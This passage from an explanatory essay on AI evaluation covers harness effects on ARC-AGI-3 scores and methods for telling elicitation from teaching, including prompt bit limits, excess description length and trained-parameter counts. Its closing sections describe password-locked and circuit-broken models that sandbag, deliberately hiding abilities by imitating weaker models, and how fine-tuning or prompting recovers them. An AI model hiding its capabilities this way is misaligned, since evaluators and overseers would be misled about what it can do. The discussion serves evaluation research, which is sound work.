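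In July 2026, OpenAI raised a different objection in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. It pointed out that the official software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the conversation grew too long. The model could still see recent moves and its brief notes, but not the thinking behind them. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older messages instead of dropping them (compaction), as it does in its own products.

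| Model and games | Official or standard harness (%) | With retained reasoning and compaction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7 | 99.9 |

The squared formula exaggerates such differences. If GPT-5.6 Sol had finished every level at a steady pace, it would have taken about 2.7 times as many actions as the human baseline to score 13.3%, and about 1.6 times as many to score 38.3%.

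François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted much of OpenAI's argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he still ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer can use. His distinction is close to METR's distinction between general advice and hints for one task. ARC Prize now reports both conditions with separate labels.

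The results for Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness let the model choose which notes to keep, while the other harness also kept the model's private reasoning and summarised long conversations. ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a consistent way to compare companies' models, and thinks a future general intelligence should succeed with it. The other harness shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with that harness and 35.2% with the standard one. Astra should have had little private reasoning to keep at that setting, so the summaries may explain most of the difference.

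Reports that mix the two conditions are misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many people, including its own journalists, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, and the improvement is still very large.

Retained reasoning and compaction give the model only what it has already seen or worked out. The result of the human test depends on the baseline for people. Ordinary players already remember their last few moves, so being allowed to remember them would not help, and the evaluator would correctly conclude that memory unlocked a latent ability in the model. But if a new player took over after every move, with only a list of moves and some short notes, letting one person play the whole game would help a great deal, and the evaluator would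 wrongly conclude that memory added information.

Letting a model write code complicates the comparison with people in a different way. In a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra wrote its own programs to find routes through mazes and predict the movements of guards. ARC Prize points out that its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, and treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Giving people an interpreter wouldn't make the comparison fair, because it would help programmers but be useless to most other people.

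### One puzzle with four aids

Suppose a small model has to open a vault in a building with 12 rooms. The code is the product of two three-digit numbers, each written on the wall of a different room. One of those rooms is locked, and the key is in the library. Players may enter only eight rooms. The scaffold gives the model a floor plan, a calculator, a reminder to check its work, and the next subgoal, "Get the key from the library." The model opens the vault, but this doesn't show which of the four aids it needed.

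The evaluator therefore tries each aid separately, both on the model and on groups of people who have five minutes and no paper. The scores are invented.

| Aid | People who open the vault (%) | Model's success rate (%) | Verdict of the human test | What the aid adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 20 | | |
| Floor plan | 55 | 35 | Added information | Task knowledge |
| Calculator | 65 | 40 | Added information | Computation |
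| Reminder to check | 41 | 30 | Unlocked latent ability | More care |
| Next subgoal | 62 | 45 | Added information | Task knowledge |

The calculator and the subgoal both count as adding information under the human test. But the calculator only multiplies numbers that the player has found, which anyone who knows long multiplication could do. The subgoal gives the player the location of the key, which the player couldn't work out by arithmetic.

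Giving people more time and some paper can distinguish them. Suppose people now have half an hour but can still enter only eight rooms. Without aid, 62% open the vault, compared with 64% with the calculator and 86% with the subgoal. The calculator now helps very little because people can do the multiplication themselves, while the subgoal still raises the success rate by 24 points.

The floor plan counts as task knowledge because it shows rooms that the player hasn't visited. A plan that the scaffold drew from the model's own exploration would be a form of memory.

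The gains from each aid alone may not add up when the model gets all four. For example, a calculator doesn't help a player who never finds both numbers, so it may help more once the player has the subgoal. Testing every combination would take 2⁴ = 16 conditions. Starting with all four aids and removing one at a time takes only five, but if two aids do the same job, both will look unnecessary.

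## Measuring added information without human subjects

Recruiting a new group of people for every part of a prompt is slow and expensive. An evaluator can instead calculate how much information an intervention could contain, measure how much a model learns from training examples, or test elicitation methods on models whose abilities researchers have deliberately hidden. These methods measure different things, so their results can conflict with those of the human test.

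### Counting the bits in a prompt

A prompt can't contain more information than its length allows. If a model's vocabulary has V tokens, there are Vᵏ possible prompts of k tokens, so a fixed prompt carries at most

k × log₂ V bits

"Let's think step by step" is about six tokens long. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it can carry at most 6 × 16.6, or about 100, bits of information.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four options each, and the correct answers follow no pattern. The answer key contains 2,000 bits, two for each question. A 100-bit prompt could spell out 50 of the answers. The best possible code would instead give a little information about every question and raise the score from 25%, the score from guessing, to about 42%. If a six-token prompt takes a model from 25% to 80%, most of the gain can't come from answers encoded in the prompt.

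This argument works only if every question uses the same prompt. If the evaluator writes a separate hint for each question, a single token such as "B" can reveal the answer. The argument also fails if the answers follow a short rule. The note on *manquer* takes one line but helps with any number of sentences about missing someone. A low limit therefore rules out a hidden answer key, but not useful task knowledge.

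The limit is also generous, because most sequences of six tokens are gibberish that nobody would use as a prompt. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, get a tighter count from a language model's probabilities. A prompt with probability P under the model takes −log₂ P bits to encode, so ordinary sentences take fewer bits than strange ones. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, estimate roughly one bit per character for technical English. At that rate, the 24 characters of "Let's think step by step" take about 24 bits instead of 100.

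Arora and Zhang counted the bits needed to describe how to build an image-recognition system. They imagined an expert reader who knew everything humanity knew when the test was created, but nothing discovered since. This expert would understand "Train with momentum 0.9" immediately, but would need an explanation of any technique invented later. They estimated that describing ResNet-152, a well-known network, to this reader would take 729 bits. A reader who didn't know calculus would need far more. Counting bits avoids experiments on people, but the evaluator still has to decide what the reader already knows.

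### Choosing a prompt by its score

An evaluator can also add information about the test to a prompt through the way they choose it. If the evaluator writes M candidates in advance and keeps the one with the best test score, the choice can reveal at most log₂ M bits about the answers, or about 10 bits for 1,000 candidates. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proves a related limit for any procedure with a limited number of possible outputs.

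Ten bits can still change a score noticeably, for example when an evaluator tries many roles and reports the best one. If 1,000 useless prompts each led the model to a different set of random guesses on the 1,000 four-option questions, the best set would score about 29% on average, instead of 25%.

M has to include every prompt the evaluator could have ended up with, not just those they tried. Suppose someone rewrites a prompt ten times and sees a whole-number score from 0 to 100 before each rewrite. There are 101¹⁰ possible series of scores, and each could lead to a different final prompt, so the limit is about 67 bits. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) shows that an analyst can control this kind of bias by limiting the information used at each step, even if nobody can fully describe how the analyst makes decisions.

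The log₂ M limit covers only information that leaks through the choice of prompt. If the person who wrote the candidate prompts had seen the answers, the answers may already be in the prompts.

Akinwande and colleagues use the same kind of counting to limit how much worse a tuned prompt can do on new questions. If the evaluator tuned it on n questions, then with 95% confidence

new error ≤ tuning error + √[(k ln V + ln 20) / 2n]

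For six tokens and 10,000 tuning questions, the last term is about 6 percentage points. With 100 questions it is 60 points, which is almost no guarantee. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) addresses this problem by starting from better assumptions about which prompts are likely to work. The tighter count also helps a lot. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, Akinwande and colleagues could guarantee an error of at most 32%, within 6 points of the error they measured. But like a test on held-out questions, this guarantee doesn't show where a gain came from.

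### Why a few bits can be enough

A short prompt can elicit a large ability because it only has to identify the ability. About 20 bits can identify one book out of a million, although the book itself contains far more information. Similarly, "Translate into French" identifies the ability to translate without supplying the French vocabulary or grammar needed to do it.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turn this idea into a measure. The complexity of a task is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that reaches a chosen score on it. A program that can call on a language model may be much shorter than one that can't, and the difference is the information that the model contains about the task:

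information in the model = C(task) − C(task | model)

The program can include a compressed prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights, so the measure puts prompting and fine-tuning on one scale.

The programs were often very short. Before adaptation, the three models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A program of 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo3-7B's BLEU score for English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4.

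These models had only learned to predict text. After their developers trained them further to be useful assistants, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the scores. This may be partly because the later training included practice data for the maths and instruction-following tests. But a model's training history clearly affects how many bits an evaluator needs, even for the same task and target score.

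Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues can only report the shortest they found. A short program is good evidence that most of the ability was already in the model, but a long one is weaker evidence that the ability was missing, because someone may later find a shorter program. No natural cutoff in length separates elicitation from teaching, and the researchers don't set one.

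### Excess description length

When an evaluator fine-tunes a model, the information goes into its weights instead of its prompt. Donoway and colleagues measure how much of it helps with new questions. Excess description length (EDL) takes four steps:

1. Before the model trains on an example, record its loss on the right answer. If the model gave that answer probability *p*, the loss is −log₂ *p* bits.
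2. Train the model on the example and go on to the next one.
3. When training is over, measure the average loss on new test questions.
4. Subtract this final loss from each loss recorded in step 1, and add up the results.

In symbols, with ℓᵢ for the loss on example *i* before training on it,

EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − final test loss)

Suppose there are four training examples and the final test loss is 0.5 bits.

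| Example | Probability of the right answer | Loss before training on it (bits) | Loss above the final 0.5 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 71% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 71% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | | 4 | 2 |

The EDL is 2 bits. To see why, suppose Alice has the four answers and wants to send them to Bob, who has the questions and an identical copy of the untrained model. They use the model's predictions to compress each answer, then both train on it before Alice sends the next. Alice sends 4 bits in total. With the final model, she would still need 0.5 bits for each new answer, or 2 bits for four of them. The other 2 bits are information the model learned and can use on other questions. Training may continue for several more passes, but only the losses from the first pass count in step 1.

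### Telling elicitation from teaching

Donoway and colleagues expect EDL to behave differently when training brings out an old ability than when it teaches a new one. They show why with a simple example, a translation task with 100 equally common words. One model can't translate any of the words at first, but learns each from one example. Until it has learned a word, it has a loss of 5 bits on that word, as if it were guessing among 32 translations. A second model can already translate every word, but needs one example to identify the task as translation. Its loss is 5 bits on that example and zero afterwards.

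| Training examples | EDL per example, model that must learn the words | EDL per example, model that knows the words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1.34 | 0.05 |
| 200 | 1.50 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.005 |

EDL per example falls from the start for the model that knows the words. For the model that doesn't, it rises until the model has seen most of the words and then falls. After 1,000 examples, total EDL is 5 bits for the model that knows the words and about 500 bits for the one that doesn't.

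The totals are misleading when there are few examples. After ten examples, the model that must learn the words has learned nearly ten of them, but its total EDL is only 2.6 bits. The total is low because the model still fails on about 90 words, so its final loss is almost as high as its early losses. An evaluator who saw only this total could mistake teaching for elicitation, so it is important to measure EDL at several dataset sizes.

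### What else affects EDL

Random labels should give an EDL of about zero, which makes them a useful check here, as they were for few-shot prompts. If a coin toss decides whether each answer is yes or no, the loss is 1 bit per answer before and after training, however long the model trains. EDL can be negative if training makes the model overconfident. A model that gave 90% probability to answers that were right half the time would have a final loss of about 1.7 bits per answer.

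Answer format can distort the results. If every training answer begins "The answer is", the first few examples mostly teach the model that phrase, and the early EDL has little to do with the task. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself or teaching the format beforehand. Either method separates specification from task knowledge, much as full instructions do in a few-shot experiment.

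EDL also depends on the training method. Suppose a slower method gives losses of 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 bits on the same four examples and reaches the same final loss of 0.5 bits. The EDL is then 3 bits instead of 2. Evaluators should therefore use the same training method for all the results they compare.

In the earlier case of 16 equally likely rules, a single yes-or-no answer can also add 4 bits to EDL. If the answer to a question is "yes" under only one rule, the learner gives "yes" a probability of 1/16, so a "yes" adds 4 bits. A "no" has a probability of 15/16 and adds less than 0.1 bits. The one-bit limit that Donoway and colleagues give for a yes-or-no answer is therefore true only on average.

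### Experiments with real models

*Bits That Count* (2026), the companion paper, measures EDL in real language models on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough for a model to reach a large part of its best performance. Donoway and colleagues summarise the main results, from models with 1 to 14 billion parameters in the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories families. EDL per token fell steadily with more data when a model already had the ability, and rose at first when it didn't. When the researchers shuffled the labels, EDL dropped to nearly zero.

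In the most convincing experiment, the researchers taught models a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, before measuring EDL on a task that needed it. The models then needed 10 to 100 times less information to learn the task, and the pattern changed from teaching to elicitation. The researchers knew the models had the skill because they had taught it, so the result is better evidence for EDL than a correlation between low EDL and tasks that merely seem familiar.

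Donoway and colleagues also trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. Adapters began to do worse than full fine-tuning when EDL passed a threshold, which was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter for elicitation and more than 1 bit per trained parameter for teaching. For an adapter with 10,000 parameters, that is about 100 to 1,000 bits for elicitation and more than 10,000 bits for teaching. The researchers don't yet have a theory that explains these thresholds, so an evaluator shouldn't assume the same values hold for every model.

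### Counting trained parameters

A simpler approach is to measure how few of a model's parameters need to change to improve its performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. If the original scored 40% and the fully fine-tuned model scored 80%, recovering half the gap would bring the score to 60%. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. The share of the gap recovered followed an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the number of trained parameters increased, across tasks, model sizes and model families.

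A hundred 16-bit parameters can hold at most 1,600 bits, about as much as a 100-token prompt, and they probably hold much less. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) found in *Physics of Language Models* that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, or 200 bits for 100 parameters. That estimate comes from models trained on large sets of facts, so it is only a rough guide to what a few random parameters can hold.

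The number of parameters needed also depends on how the evaluator trains them. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained 13 parameters, a total of 208 bits, to improve Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K. The model's score rose from 76% to 91% with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and gets a reward for correct answers, but only to 83% with supervised training on written solutions. An evaluator who used only supervised training would have needed far more parameters and might have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the ability.

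Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and may mostly have learned to write longer answers. If so, the gain came from extra computation. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly finds that reinforcement learning mostly changes the model's choice among tokens that were already likely. But some of the gain may also have come from fixing the format. In another of their set-ups, Morris and colleagues report that the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before any training, which leaves much less room for training 13 parameters to improve the score. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models, perhaps because Qwen had been trained on similar problems.

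### Models with a hidden ability

All these measures would be easier to trust if evaluators could check them against known answers. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models for this purpose in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For example, a 7-billion-parameter coding model imitated a 1-billion-parameter one. They then tried to bring out the hidden ability without the password.

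Under one definition, a model possesses a capability if it shows that capability under some "reasonable" prompt that doesn't effectively provide it. A request to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that includes a bilingual dictionary isn't. This definition is close to the one in the Codex paper, and both leave evaluators to judge which prompts provide an ability, though the judgement is easy for a password.

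Fine-tuning usually recovered the hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it, and 512 weren't much better than four. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, it took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues think this may be because a one-letter answer is less informative and easier to memorise than a full solution. Training on one subject usually restored performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

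Demonstrations written by a weaker model worked less well. The locked model ended up better than the weaker model but often far below its own score with the password. Reinforcement learning without any demonstrations often worked, but it failed when the locked model's attempts were so bad that there was almost nothing to reward. As a check, the researchers also trained locked models on more answers from the weak model they were already imitating. Accuracy rose slightly on two of the four main tasks, even though these answers were no better than what the models were already writing.

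Greenblatt and colleagues added the locks by fine-tuning, which may make them unusually easy to remove. To test this, they trained very small models with the lock from the start, and these needed two to four times as much data to unlock. Abilities that nobody hid on purpose could be even harder to find, because the researchers had trained the strong model specifically on each task before locking it.

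In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) used circuit-breaking to make the hidden ability harder to recover. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), this method changes both the model's answers and its internal activity when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting could still bring out the hidden ability in both kinds of model, but steering (changing a model's internal activity while it runs) could not. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model, so an evaluator who could only write prompts would have concluded that it couldn't code.

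### What the human test would say

Nobody seems to have tried these interventions on people, so the verdicts below come from reasoning rather than human data. People can't be fine-tuned, and the closest equivalent is letting them study the same examples.

| Intervention on a locked model | Likely effect on people | Likely verdict of the human test | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The password | None | Unlocked latent ability | Yes |
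| A few easy multiple-choice examples in the prompt, after full instructions | Almost none | Unlocked latent ability | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on one correct program | Little for programmers, perhaps some for beginners | Depends on the people | Only with programmers |
| Fine-tuning on several hundred exam questions with answers | Probably a gain | Added information | No |

The last verdict is wrong because the locked model could already answer the questions when given the password. Ordinary students would learn facts from several hundred solved questions, while the model mainly has to learn to stop imitating a weaker one. Experts who have agreed to answer like beginners would be a better comparison. A few correct answers might lead them to stop pretending, just as they lead the model to stop imitating. But an evaluator can choose this group only after finding out or guessing that the model has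 hidden abilities.

EDL wouldn't be zero for a locked model either. Suppose a model has learned to give wrong answers and assigns the right answer a probability of 1%. Its loss on the first example would be about 6.6 bits, although it needs no new facts. If a few examples then unlocked it, EDL per example would fall quickly, the pattern Donoway and colleagues associate with elicitation.

### Choosing between the methods

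| Method | What it measures | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Human test | Whether the intervention helps people | The text of the intervention and suitable people |
| Bit limit | The most information a prompt could carry | The prompt and the size of the vocabulary |
| Task complexity | The shortest known way to reach a score with a model | The model's weights |
| EDL | Usable information absorbed during supervised fine-tuning | The ability to train the model and see its probabilities, plus new test questions |
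| Parameter count | How few trained numbers recover a gain | The model's weights |
| Password-locked models | Whether an elicitation method finds a known ability | The ability to train a model and hide something in it |

The human test and EDL can disagree when an intervention supplies only a specification, such as the meaning of X in the sentence-labelling task. The human test counts this as added information, but if a model learned it from fine-tuning, its EDL would be small and would show the elicitation pattern. Both results are correct, because the human test detects whether any information was added and EDL measures how much the model absorbed.

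The bit limit is most useful when an elicitation doesn't improve human performance. Suppose a six-token password raises a model's score on a long coding test. People can't use the password, and its 100 bits are far too few to hold the programs, so the higher score is strong evidence that the model already had the ability. The limit doesn't support the same conclusion for the Base64 version of *Tu me manques*, because that text is long enough to contain the whole answer.

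EDL can't settle such cases because it measures fine-tuning, not prompts. An evaluator could fine-tune a model on the examples from a few-shot prompt, but that might have a different effect from prompting. A better method for prompts is to compare the model's loss on the right answers with and without the prompt, which estimates the conditional usable information described earlier. This requires access to the model's probabilities. An outside evaluator who can only send text and read replies can use only the bit limit and the human test.
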